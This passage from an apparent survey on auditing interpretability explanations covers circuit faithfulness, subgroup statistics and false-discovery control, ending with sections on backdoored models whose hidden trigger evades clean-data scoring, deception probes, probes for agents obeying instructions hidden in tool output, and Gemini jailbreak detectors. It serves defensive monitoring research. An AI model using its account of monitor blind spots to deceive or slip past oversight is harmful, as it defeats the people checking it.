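Sorting each input into one group assumes that the model uses one mechanism per input. Studies of two of the same tasks suggest that models often combine several.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied entity binding with prompts that list who loves what (Ann ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea) and then ask what Tim loves. They considered three ways in which a model could find the answer:

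- The positional mechanism works out that the question concerns the fourth pair and retrieves the drink or food from that position.
- The lexical mechanism looks for whatever goes with "Tim".
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to "tea" itself, set up earlier in the computation.

On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms produce the same answer. To tell them apart, the researchers copied activations from a second prompt in which the pairs were rearranged and the question was about Ann. With these activations, the positional mechanism should produce "jam", the lexical one "ale" and the reflexive one "pie".

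With 20 pairs in the list, the positional mechanism controlled the answer almost alone at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the other two mechanisms made up for its imprecision. Gur-Arieh and colleagues then predicted the score of the *i*-th item in the list as a sum of three terms:

*Y*ᵢ = *w*(pos) · *N*(*i*; *P*, *σ*²) + *w*(lex) · [*i* = *L*] + *w*(ref) · [*i* = *R*]

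*P*, *L* and *R* are the positions that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. *N* is a bell curve centred on *P*, wider for positions in the middle of the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. The weights *w* set the strength of each mechanism, and the lexical and reflexive weights vary with position. In Gemma-2-2B, this sum matched the model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. A version with only an exact positional mechanism reached 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every item the same probability.

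Rai and colleagues' groups partly fit this picture. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, DCD-Cluster put questions about the first and last boxes in groups of their own and mixed the middle positions. But Llama's circuits for the first and last boxes failed on each other's prompts, even though the positional mechanism is supposed to dominate at both ends. The same mechanism might use different connections at the two ends, or the model might process lists of eight boxes differently from lists of 20 pairs. Either way, the balance between the mechanisms changes gradually along the list, so k-means has to draw boundaries that may not exist in the model.

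Arithmetic problems are even harder to divide into separate groups. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a circuit in Llama3-8B with an average faithfulness of 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Its neurons implement a collection of narrow rules, not the general calculating procedure that the high average might suggest. One neuron, for example, is active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation.

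They tested these rules by ablating all the neurons assigned to one rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95% on prompts that fit the rule, and by less on other prompts. Each prompt fits several rules, which partly explains why accuracy on the matching prompts didn't fall further. For example, "226 − 68 =" has an even first number and a result between 150 and 180, so it belongs to at least two overlapping groups. A method that assigns each prompt to a single group can't represent this overlap, but a researcher could instead label each prompt with every rule that applies.

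### The choice of unit and attribution method

Rai and colleagues' addition circuits transferred almost perfectly between wordings. This could happen even if the model uses dozens of narrow rules, because their circuits treat each feed-forward layer as a single unit. Two prompts that use different neurons in the same layer can therefore have the same attribution pattern.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured the effect of this choice. On six tasks and five models, the researchers found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task by keeping the 10% of units with the highest attribution. They did this once with whole components (attention heads and feed-forward layers) as the units and once with individual neurons. The task's circuit then consisted of the units that appeared in the circuits for at least half of the prompts.

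They measure consistency as reuse, the average share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity is the damage to a task from ablating its own circuit minus the average damage from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. They repeated both measurements with a second attribution method, relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient in EAP-IG with a signal that preserves total attribution from one layer to the next.

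| Unit | Attribution method | Median reuse | Specificity, in points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Component-level circuits are similar across prompts for the same task, but they are also similar across different tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them feed-forward layers. Neuron-level circuits are specific to their task, but those for two prompts from the same task seem to have little in common. SAE features do not solve this problem, since in Gemma-2-2B they were about as task-specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent across prompts for the same task.

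Low reuse among neurons might partly reflect noise. The models had between about 229,000 and 350,000 neurons, so the top 10% must include tens of thousands with tiny scores, whose ranking could change from prompt to prompt by chance. However, reuse was much lower for neurons than for components at every circuit size tested, from 1% to 30%. Ablating the few neurons that did recur also usually did far more damage than ablating the same number of other neurons.

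Franco and colleagues found clearer clusters when they grouped prompts by finer units, moving from components to connections to connections with a direction. They traced prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese through mGPT, which used largely the same components for all four languages. Grouping by signals, however, separated the prompts first by name order and then by language. An auditor who compared only components would probably have concluded that the model handles all four languages the same way.

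The attribution method matters just as much. For the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP overlapped by only 0.23, where 1 means identical. The EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. A grouping is therefore much more convincing if it appears with both methods rather than only one.

Circuits with different connections don't necessarily use different mechanisms. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found one circuit for the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both favoured the right name on every prompt. A gradient-based method also returned different circuits when only the names in the prompts changed.

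Part of this freedom comes from the loose standard the circuits had to meet. Chen and colleagues used another search method and found that the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 0.06 when the circuits were trained only to choose the right name, and by 0.34 when they had to match the model's full output probabilities. DCD-Cluster computes its patterns on the full model without a random search, which avoids one source of arbitrary differences, but it could still separate prompts by irrelevant features such as the names.

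Chen and colleagues also found that pooling prompts made three connections look indispensable. Those three alone were enough to get the right name on 86.7% of prompts, and a search that excluded them found no good circuit for the mixed prompts. When the researchers searched each name order separately, they found circuits that worked well without the three connections.

### How far to split

At one extreme, a researcher could give every input its own circuit. Each circuit would fit its input well, but a list of 1,000 circuits for 1,000 inputs would not show what the inputs have in common or predict how the model will handle a new input.

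Circuits from single prompts are also noisy. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reduces the noise by expressing one fact in several ways and combining each feature's scores *Φ* over the *m* phrasings:

(1/*m* · Σ *Φ*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

With *ρ* = ½, the result favours features that recur across phrasings, and with *ρ* = 2 it favours features that are strong on any one of them. Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings, and another scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest, so their ordinary averages are equal. With *ρ* = ½ the first feature gets 1 and the second gets 0.25, while with *ρ* = 2 the first still gets 1 but the second gets 2. Comparing the two versions helps separate the part of a mechanism that is common across phrasings from the part that depends on wording.

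Inputs with different attribution patterns may often still have some features in common. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces the features behind a probe's output, so attribution patterns are available for probes as well as circuits. Across 100 prompts per concept, the patterns differed in their peripheral features, but the features that best predicted the probe's output appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Splitting the prompts by every difference between their patterns would hide these shared features.

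Scores alone don't show when to stop splitting. Rai and colleagues calculated the score of the best circuit for each input, but they treat it only as a check that the circuits cover the data. Suppose seven circuits all have a true score of 0.80 on every input, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of the seven scores would average about 0.94. Because faithfulness can exceed 1, taking the highest score also favors circuits that overshoot.

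For mixtures of tasks, Rai and colleagues chose the number of groups with the gap statistic, which compares how tight the groups are with how tight the same number of groups would be in evenly scattered data. They used the smallest number at which adding another group brought no clear improvement. On the GPT-2 mixture of two tasks with three variants each, this gave 6 to 12 groups, depending on the clustering procedure. On mixtures of two or three variants of one task, the median was 10 groups. They therefore set the number of groups to the known number of variants, which an auditor looking for unnamed subgroups can't do.

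Their experiments suggest a more practical rule, though it is only a proposal here. Start with one group, and accept a split only if it passes these checks on inputs not used to find the circuits:

- Each new circuit does well on its own group.
- Each circuit does worse on the other group than that group's own circuit, by more than the noise floor.
- Random splits of the same sizes do not produce a similar pattern.
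- The split appears again with a second attribution method.

In GPT-2 small, the split between names and letters passes the second check, but the split by name order probably fails it, because the giver-first circuit does almost as well on recipient-first prompts as the recipient-first circuit does. The rule's main weakness is that it can miss a real difference when one circuit contains both mechanisms. That may have happened here, since Franco and colleagues' traces suggest that the model uses different cues for the two name orders. Accepting a split when only one circuit fails would catch more such cases, but it would split 93 of Rai and colleagues' 136 pairs instead of 7, and many of the extra splits might reflect weak circuits, as with the full stops.

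Comparing groups in pairs can also give inconsistent answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the transfer test failed in both directions between questions about the eighth box and questions about the third or fourth, so the rule would separate them. The test did not fail in both directions between the eighth box and any of the other five, so the rule would give no reason to separate those. This is partly because the test counted overshoots as successes. For example, the eighth-box circuit scored 1.22 on first-box questions, while the first-box circuit scored 0.80 on them.

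Even a good split is of limited use until someone can assign new inputs to the groups, which Rai and colleagues leave as an open problem. Computing a new attribution pattern with EAP-IG requires a counterfactual prompt and a pair of answers to compare. An auditor can write these for a test set but will rarely have them for a real user's message. ACC++ needs no counterfactual prompt, so comparing a new trace with a typical circuit from each cluster might work better. But both methods require running the model, so they can explain an answer only afterwards. A classifier that reads only the text could choose a circuit in advance, but it would make mistakes.

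The auditor should score each input with the circuit that the assignment method chose for it, not with the best circuit available. If the method always assigns a small group to the wrong circuit, the average score will barely change, so the auditor should also check the assignments for each group separately.

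## Telling a real subgroup failure from chance

Named tests, clustering and attribution patterns can give an auditor dozens of candidate subgroups, some of which will score badly by chance. In a well-known example, the ISIS-2 trial compared aspirin with a placebo in more than 17,000 heart attack patients. According to *Current misconception 3*, 9.4% of the aspirin group died within a month, compared with 11.8% of the placebo group. To show how unreliable subgroup results can be, the researchers split the patients by astrological sign. Aspirin looked useless among Libras and Geminis, of whom 150 died on aspirin and 147 on the placebo, but it seemed to halve the death rate among Capricorns.

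### Why the worst subgroup looks bad

Suppose an explanation matches the model on 90% of inputs in each of 100 separate subgroups, and an auditor tests 50 inputs from each. Each subgroup has just under a 1% chance of scoring 78% or lower, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does is 61%. With ten subgroups, it would be 9%.

Significance tests have the same problem. If an auditor runs *m* independent tests at the 5% level and nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^*m*. As *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) notes, this exceeds 64% for 20 tests and 99% for 100.

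Chance also inflates the usual summaries of how much groups differ. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) simulated 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups. They tried six summaries, including the gap between the best and worst groups and the largest deviation from the average, and all six overstated the true differences. The overstatement grew as the number of groups rose and each group shrank. An explanation could therefore look more uneven across 40 languages than across 15 age groups only because each language has fewer inputs.

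Lum and colleagues recommend using the variance between groups, because its bias is easy to calculate:

expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

In the example with 100 subgroups, the true variance is zero and the sampling variance is 0.9 × 0.1 / 50, or 0.0018. The scores would have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points even though the subgroups are identical. Subtracting the sampling variance corrects the estimate of the true variance. A confidence interval made by resampling the data needs a further correction, because resampling adds the same noise again. In 1,000 simulations where all groups were equal, the usual 95% intervals never contained the true value, while intervals corrected for both sources of noise contained it over 99% of the time.

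Choosing the subgroup with the worst score also exaggerates how badly the explanation does there, because part of that score is likely to be bad luck. Scoring the same inputs again would reproduce the bad luck, so the auditor needs to score new inputs from that subgroup to find out how much worse the explanation really does there.

### Decoys and a holdout set

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a procedure called JANUS for deciding which subgroup results to report. It audits a language model's own errors, not an explanation's. The auditor first fixes a list of yes-or-no properties, such as "the question is long", without looking at the errors in the data. The auditor then divides the test inputs into a discovery set and a holdout set and follows these steps:

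1. For each property, subtract the error rate of the discovery inputs without it from the error rate of those with it.
2. Make decoys by repeatedly picking a property at random and shuffling its yes and no labels among the inputs. A decoy covers as many inputs as the original property but has no real connection with the errors.
3. For a possible threshold *τ*, count the real properties, *R*(*τ*), and the decoys, *D*(*τ*), whose differences are at least *τ* in either direction. If there are *L* real properties and *K* decoys, the estimated false discovery proportion is (*L*/*K*) · *D*(*τ*) / max(1, *R*(*τ*)).
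4. Use the smallest threshold at which this estimate is no more than 0.10, and select every property that reaches it.
5. Measure the selected properties again on the holdout set. Confirm a property if both groups have enough inputs, the same group still has the higher error rate, and the difference is at least 10 percentage points.

Suppose there are ten real properties and 200 decoys, and six of the properties and eight of the decoys reach some threshold. Since 4% of the decoys reached it by chance, we would expect about 0.4 of the ten real properties to do the same. The estimated fraction of the six that passed by chance is 0.4 / 6, or about 0.07, so this threshold is acceptable.

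Repantis and colleagues tested JANUS on 160 questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 had to answer by looking up codes in linked tables. The model got 58 wrong, and JANUS confirmed six of ten properties. The error rate was 65% when getting from project to code took three lookups and 7.5% when it took one. Four of the other confirmed properties were combinations that included the three-lookup condition, so five of the six are one finding. The sixth was a lower error rate when the necessary rows came late in the tables. The researchers had deliberately made the three-lookup questions difficult, so the experiment shows that JANUS can recover a large known effect.

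JANUS confirmed no subgroup failures in samples from two public benchmarks. It used 150 questions from MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and 115 from LongBench v2, which asks about long documents. A search tool called SliceLine found a subgroup of the LongBench questions with a 93% error rate, compared with 51% overall, but this is unconfirmed because JANUS had not tested that exact combination of properties.

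A separate analysis of the LongBench answers shows how much a selected result can shrink on held-out data. In the discovery half, the error rate was 36 points lower on questions with a high density of entity phrases (roughly, names), but in the holdout half it was only 5 points lower. If this had been the only property tested, the probability of the original difference arising by chance would have been about 0.008. But it was the most extreme of 34 properties, and adjusting for that raises the probability to 0.28.

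### The Benjamini–Hochberg method

The usual adjustment is the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Repantis and colleagues compared with JANUS. It starts with a p-value for each property, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the property is unrelated to the errors. Shuffling the labels gives these p-values directly.

The method aims to limit the false discovery rate, which is the share of reported findings that are false, averaged over repeated audits. It ranks the *L* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank *r* for which

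*p*₍ᵣ₎ ≤ *q* · *r* / *L*

where *q* is the false discovery rate the auditor will accept. It then accepts the first *r* properties. Suppose *q* is 0.10 and the smallest of ten p-values are 0.004, 0.025, 0.028 and 0.20, with the rest larger. The cut-offs for the first four ranks are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The third p-value meets its cut-off, so the method accepts the first three, even though the second missed its own.

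At *q* = 0.10, Benjamini–Hochberg selected the same six properties as JANUS on the table questions and none on the benchmarks. At *q* = 0.05, it selected two. Testing each property at the 5% level without adjustment selected four. Benjamini–Hochberg could select more at *q* = 0.10 because the sixth-smallest of the ten p-values only has to be below 0.06, so two of the six properties must have had p-values between 0.05 and 0.06. All six also passed the holdout check.

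To measure false alarms, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors 50,000 times in each audit, so any pattern was false by construction. JANUS confirmed at least one pattern in 2.6% to 8.5% of runs, compared with 1.4% to 1.6% for Benjamini–Hochberg with the same holdout check. JANUS did worst on LongBench, where it used only 100 decoys for 41 properties. With so few decoys, there can easily be none above a high threshold, which makes the estimated false discovery proportion zero. Using 1,000 decoys cut the false confirmation rate there from 8.4% to 3.7%. An auditor with a fixed list of properties therefore has little reason to prefer decoys to Benjamini–Hochberg, but the holdout check is useful with either.

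### Searches that keep proposing subgroups

Many searches have no fixed list of patterns to test, because a person or a language model proposes new ones after seeing earlier results. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to search for patterns, such as dishes for which another model writes longer recipes in French than in English. Without statistical tests, the methods had false discovery rates between 0.4 and nearly 1.

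Madras and colleagues then gave each method half the queries for proposing patterns and used the other half to test the proposals on new outputs. They converted each p-value into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 when the pattern is false, using

*E* = *κp*^(*κ* − 1)

with *κ* fixed in advance between 0 and 1. If *κ* is 0.5, a p-value of 0.0001 becomes an e-value of 50. To keep the false discovery rate at or below *α* with up to *K* patterns, the auditor accepts the *k* patterns with the largest e-values, for the largest *k* at which the *k*-th e-value is at least *K*/(*αk*). With ten patterns and *α* at 0.10, one e-value of 50 is not enough, but two are.

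This brought the false discovery rate down to around the 10% target, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average. However, the guarantee holds no matter how much the patterns overlap. The auditor can also multiply e-values from successive batches of new data to keep testing a promising subgroup without invalidating the result. Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, recovers some of the lost discoveries by adjusting for the number of patterns actually tested instead of a maximum set in advance.

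Another check is whether errors become more common as inputs fit the subgroup's description more strongly. *GH-ESD* (2025), which finds errors in vision models, keeps a description only if this correlation is at least 0.5 and statistically significant. Similarly, if a circuit supposedly fails on long prompts, it should disagree with the model more often as prompts get longer. The check would wrongly reject some real failures, such as those that occur only for items in the middle of a list.

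### What a negative result rules out

JANUS rarely finds moderate effects in samples as small as these. Repantis and colleagues simulated data in which one property raised the error rate from 40% to 50%. JANUS confirmed the effect in 3.3% of simulations with the sample sizes of the table audit, 3.7% with those of MuSiQue and 1.5% with those of LongBench. It reached about 80% only when the true difference was 36 to 37 percentage points in the first two cases and 46 to 47 in the third. The simulated property covered half of the inputs, and a rare subgroup would be even harder to confirm. The negative results on the benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that the model's errors have no pattern.

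Repantis and colleagues give a formula for the number of holdout inputs needed:

*n* ≈ *z*² / (*δ* − *c*)² · [(*p*₀ + *δ*)(1 − *p*₀ − *δ*)/*π* + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *π*)]

Here *p*₀ is the error rate outside the subgroup, *δ* is the true difference, *c* is the smallest difference the auditor will confirm, and *π* is the subgroup's share of the inputs. For an 80% chance of passing, *z* is 0.84. If the error rates are 40% and 60% and *c* is 10 points, the auditor needs about 70 inputs when the subgroup is half of them, 360 when it is 5%, and 1,700 when it is 1%. The formula covers only the holdout check, and the property must also pass the discovery stage.

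### Adapting the tests to explanations

As with slice discovery, the auditor would replace the model's errors with the explanation's disagreements with the model. For a probe or a feature description, the rest of the procedure stays the same. For a circuit, the auditor can compare average KL divergences, since shuffling labels works with any score. If the score is a ratio of sums, each shuffle should keep the circuit's effect and the full model's effect for each prompt together.

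The discovery and holdout sets should both be separate from the prompts used to find the circuit or train the probe. If the auditor scores each test prompt with many replacement prompts, the scores for the same test prompt are not independent, so it is safer to average them and count each test prompt once.

The list of properties should include whether the model answered correctly. The John-and-Mary circuit matched nearly all of GPT-2 small's correct answers but few of its mistakes. If a model makes more mistakes on long prompts, a circuit like this would seem to fail because of length. Comparing long and short prompts separately for right and wrong answers would show whether length itself matters.

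### Noise floors for circuits

A circuit's faithfulness on a subgroup is usually one ratio calculated from many prompts, so the auditor needs to know how much it would change with a different sample. The noise floors that Rai and colleagues used in their transfer tests, each set at the difference that 95% of pairs of resamples stayed within, are one way to estimate this. Each comparison involves two subgroups, so they counted a failure only if the shortfall exceeded the larger of the two floors. The median floor of 5.6 points (out of 100) hides large differences between tasks:

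| Task and model | Lowest floor | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Repeated lists, GPT-2 small | 3.1 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| John-and-Mary, GPT-2 small | 3.1 | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| Entity binding, Qwen2.5-7B | 5.5 | 7.6 | 21.9 |
| Entity binding, Llama-3.1-8B | 9.3 | 12.1 | 12.9 |

These floors apply to samples of 200 prompts. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a floor of 5.6 points would fall to about 2.8 with 800 prompts and rise to about 18 with 20. An auditor therefore can't use a floor from a large subgroup to judge a small one.

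A floor set at 95% also produces some false alarms. If no circuit were really worse than another, roughly 2.5% of the 272 transfers in Rai and colleagues' 136 pairs, or about seven, might exceed the floor by chance. They found that 100 did, so noise in the test sets can't explain most of the failures.

However, this kind of floor treats the circuit as fixed, and the search might have found a different circuit with different prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled the prompts 100 times and repeated the whole search each time. The average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.56. At that overlap, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. They tentatively suggest requiring an overlap above 0.8, over at least 100 resamples, before calling a circuit stable.

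Some of this instability comes from the search method. Wu and colleagues found that a modified method, CEAP, gave more consistent circuits across samples than the standard EAP-IG, with similar faithfulness. But Méloux and colleagues found that a connection's effect varied a lot between prompts even when they measured it exactly, without the usual approximation. That variation could include the subgroup differences an auditor is looking for.

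Circuits with different connections can work equally well, so overlap between circuits alone doesn't show whether a fidelity gap is real. A better test would be to find a new circuit on each resample, score it on both subgroups, and count how often the gap remains.

### How many inputs to test

An auditor may also want to know how bad an explanation's worst scores are. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* gives a way to put an upper bound on a high percentile of the KL divergence. Let *p* be the percentile written as a fraction, *ε* a safety margin and *n* the number of independent inputs. The auditor sorts the scores and takes the one at position ⌈(*p* + *ε*)*n*⌉ from the bottom (the brackets mean rounding up). The probability that this score is at least as high as the true percentile is

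*F*(⌈(*p* + *ε*)*n*⌉ − 1; *n*, *p*)

where *F* is the cumulative binomial distribution, which gives the chance of at most that many successes in *n* tries with probability *p*. The bound is too low only if an unusually large number of the sampled scores fall below the true percentile.

The auditor needs 1,282 inputs to bound the 95th percentile with 95% confidence and a margin of 0.01, and uses the 52nd-highest score as the bound. About 64 of the scores should lie above the true 95th percentile, so using the 52nd allows for a sample that happens to contain fewer high scores than expected. The researchers suggest counting their million combinations as 1,000 independent samples because the combinations share prompts, which gives 92% confidence for the same percentile and margin.

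The bound applies only to the kind of input in the sample. The John-and-Mary prompts used just eight objects, and the researchers think the circuit could do very badly on other objects. Testing more prompts with the same eight objects wouldn't reveal such a failure.

An auditor who only wants to know how often an explanation fails can use the rule of three when a random sample contains no failures. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this rule, which drug regulators use for side effects that did not appear in a trial. If none of *n* cases fail, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/*n*. For 300 random inputs, that limit is about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5%.

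A rare subgroup can still fail completely within that limit. If it makes up 0.1% of inputs, the chance that 1,000 random inputs include none of it is 0.999^1,000, or 37%. The rule of three also applies within a subgroup, but the auditor then needs 300 inputs from that subgroup to bound its failure rate at 1%. Collecting them by random sampling would take about 300,000 inputs.

### Getting enough rare examples

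There are three common ways to get more examples of a rare subgroup, and each can distort the result.

In stratified sampling, the auditor labels a large pool of real inputs by subgroup and draws a set number from each. The auditor then weights each subgroup's score by its share of real use to get an overall score. A classifier usually has to label a pool this large, and it may miss the least typical members of a subgroup, on which the explanation could be worst. A larger sample doesn't fix this. In simulations of measuring disparities with error-prone group labels, *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) found that more data reduced the sampling error but not the bias. Sampling error was still the larger problem in most cases, especially for very small groups.

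In targeted collection, the auditor takes examples from a source likely to contain them, such as a published set of harmful requests. These examples may differ from ordinary inputs in source, format, length and content, and any of these differences could cause a gap. Comparing the examples with harmless inputs from the same source removes some of these differences. The collection may also overrepresent known failures, because people tend to save prompts that caused trouble.

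Generated text is the cheapest option, and it comes already labeled if a script or a language model writes each prompt to a specification. But the prompts reflect the generator's version of the subgroup, and Madras and colleagues warn that a pattern found with one way of generating prompts may not hold with another. Prompts from the same template also tend to succeed or fail together. If 200 prompts come from ten templates and the correlation between scores within a template is 0.5, they carry about as much information as 19 independent prompts. The auditor should therefore estimate the noise by resampling whole templates rather than single prompts.

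It makes sense to combine these methods, using generated prompts to find which property causes a failure and a smaller set of real examples to check that the failure also occurs in use.

### A template for reporting a subgroup result

This made-up report follows up the earlier example of a circuit for tracking objects in boxes, where clustering suggested that the circuit fails when someone moves an object:

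| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Subgroup | Prompts in which someone moves an object to another box before the question |
| How the auditor found it | Clustering 1,000 prompts with two embeddings, which gave seven candidate clusters |
| Test data | 200 new prompts with a move and 200 without, each written separately by a person |
| Measure | Share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's, with activations from another prompt as the ablation |
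| Result | 75% with a move and 3% without, a gap of 72 points (95% interval: 66 to 78) |
| Smallest gap the test could reliably detect | About 7 points, with an 80% chance of detection |
| Share of real inputs | Unknown; 5% of the original test set |

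## Judging an explanation on rare and dangerous inputs

The circuit in that made-up report fails on a kind of prompt that makes up 5% of the test set. A mechanism that matters for safety could act on far fewer inputs. Suppose it acts on one in 100,000, and two explanations are identical except that one leaves this mechanism out. They get the same score on the other 99,999 inputs. If every score lies between *a* and *b*, and the mechanism acts on a share *q* of the inputs, then

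|mean with the mechanism − mean without it| ≤ *q*(*b* − *a*)

On a scale from 0 to 1, the two means differ by at most 0.00001. More ordinary data won't help an auditor tell the explanations apart, because even an exact mean over every input, such as 0.91, could belong to either one. The incomplete explanation could even score higher if it were slightly better on common inputs, and a search for the best-scoring circuit would then choose it.

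The argument assumes that the score has an upper limit, and KL divergence has none. But even a divergence of 15, about the worst for the John-and-Mary circuit, adds only 0.00015 to the mean if it occurs on one input in 100,000.

The argument also assumes that leaving out the mechanism affects only the rare inputs. If the model also uses the same components on common inputs, leaving them out lowers the score there, and the auditor will notice. But a good average then shows only that the explanation includes those components, not that it describes what they do on the rare inputs.

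An average is still the right measure when a mistake costs about the same on every input and the costs simply add up. If a company uses feature descriptions to sort customer emails, a failure on one email in 100,000 means one email in the wrong folder. It stops being the right measure when the rare mistakes are much more harmful. If a mistake on a rare input does *k* times as much harm as one on an ordinary input, the rare inputs account for

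*qk* / (*qk* + 1 − *q*)

of the harm that mistakes could do. With *q* at one in 100,000, this is about 1% if *k* is 1,000 and 91% if *k* is a million.

### Models with a hidden trigger

In the extreme case, the test data contain no input on which the mechanism acts. Researchers can create this situation deliberately by training a model to behave normally unless the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. A simplified version of such a model is

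output(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + *T*(*x*) · *g*(*x*)

Here *f* is the ordinary behaviour, *g* is the hidden change, and *T* is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. On clean prompts, which lack the trigger, the output is *f*(*x*) whatever *g* is. A model that would sabotage a program when triggered therefore gets the same scores on clean prompts as one that would add a poem to it. Ablation doesn't separate them either. The hidden part contributes zero on every clean prompt, so replacing its contribution with zero, an average over clean prompts or the value from another clean prompt changes nothing. For the same reason, clustering the errors or the attribution patterns would not reveal the hidden change.

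Real networks don't match this formula exactly. The part that checks for the trigger has to run on every prompt, so it may slightly affect the activations even when the trigger is absent. An auditor with access to the weights could study that part directly or search for inputs that activate it. Both approaches go beyond scoring an explanation on clean data.

Hidden-trigger models are useful for testing auditors because the builder knows whether each model has a trigger and what it is. For example, an auditor could receive ten models, five of them with a trigger, and report which ones have a hidden mechanism and what sets it off. Success would be only limited evidence that the auditor can find conditions that arose during training, since a planted phrase may be easier to find. Failure would be more informative, because if a method misses planted triggers, not finding one in another model is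 no reason to think that model has none.

### Catching 100 dangerous replies in a million

Probes for rare inputs can also raise far more false alarms on ordinary inputs than there are real cases. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using plain facts stated under an instruction to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes on 398 honest and 398 deceptive replies of kinds not used in training. Some probes use logistic regression, and the others use the direction from the average honest activation to the average deceptive one ("difference of means").

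| Probe | AUROC | Lies caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, mean over tokens | 0.722 | 7.5% |
| Difference of means, last token | 0.696 | 3.3% |
| Logistic regression, learned token weights | 0.685 | 5.5% |
| Difference of means, mean over tokens | 0.679 | 1.8% |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.571 | 2.3% |

Suppose a developer runs the second probe on a million replies, 100 of which are dangerous lies. It catches about three of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so a person checking the alarms would read about 3,000 flagged replies for each lie found. The best probe in the table would catch seven or eight, with as many false alarms. Even if a probe caught all 100, 99% of its alarms would be false at this rate. For half of its alarms to be real, its false-alarm rate would have to be 0.01%.

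AUROC is a poor guide here because it summarizes performance across every possible cut-off, whereas a monitor with few false alarms flags only the inputs with the highest scores. The last probe in the table has a much lower AUROC than the one above it but detects slightly more lies.

The 3.3%, or 13 of 398 lies, is an average over two very different subgroups. The probe's AUROC was 0.959 on a set with 27 lies, in which the same reply was honest or deceptive depending on the instructions before it. On the other 371 lies, which the model told while playing a character, the AUROC was 0.669 and the probe caught 1.1%, or four lies. Most of the 13 therefore probably came from the smaller set. The estimate is also rough, because the cut-off depends on about four replies, 1% of the 398 honest ones.

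Bajwa and Poesio's figures come from cut-offs fitted to the test data. A real monitor needs a cut-off fixed in advance, which can make the results worse. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested probes that predict whether an AI agent will obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but with a cut-off chosen on separate data to keep false alarms within 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases that included an unsafe attempt. Two other monitors had cut-offs meant to allow 10% false alarms, but their false alarm rates on the test data were 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao labels the test as having too little support because it had fewer than the planned minimum of 40 unsafe cases, but being two cases short hardly explains why the probe caught none.

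An auditor should also state whether false alarms are counted per attempt or per case. Each of Gao's cases allowed up to ten attempts, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the whole case. At a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt, a case with ten independent safe attempts has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

An overall limit on false alarms doesn't guarantee a low rate in each subgroup either. In the same experiment, a monitor that read only the text had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall and 14.3% on tasks involving the workplace chat program Slack. Both rates are based on only two false alarms, both on Slack tasks.

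### Nine error rates for the Gemini probes

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran a much larger test by subgroup. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They report nine separate error rates, with requests grouped by length, number of conversation turns and type of prompt. Four rates measure false alarms on harmless requests, including security questions that resemble attacks. The other five measure missed attacks, including two rates for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards.

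Most of the probes learned only from short inputs. The long test inputs ran to as many as a million tokens, and training on such inputs is expensive because their activations don't fit in the memory of the processors. These are the results for three probes:

| Error rate | Attention probe | Redesigned probe | Attention probe also trained on long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
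| Short everyday requests | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Short security questions | 10.1% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
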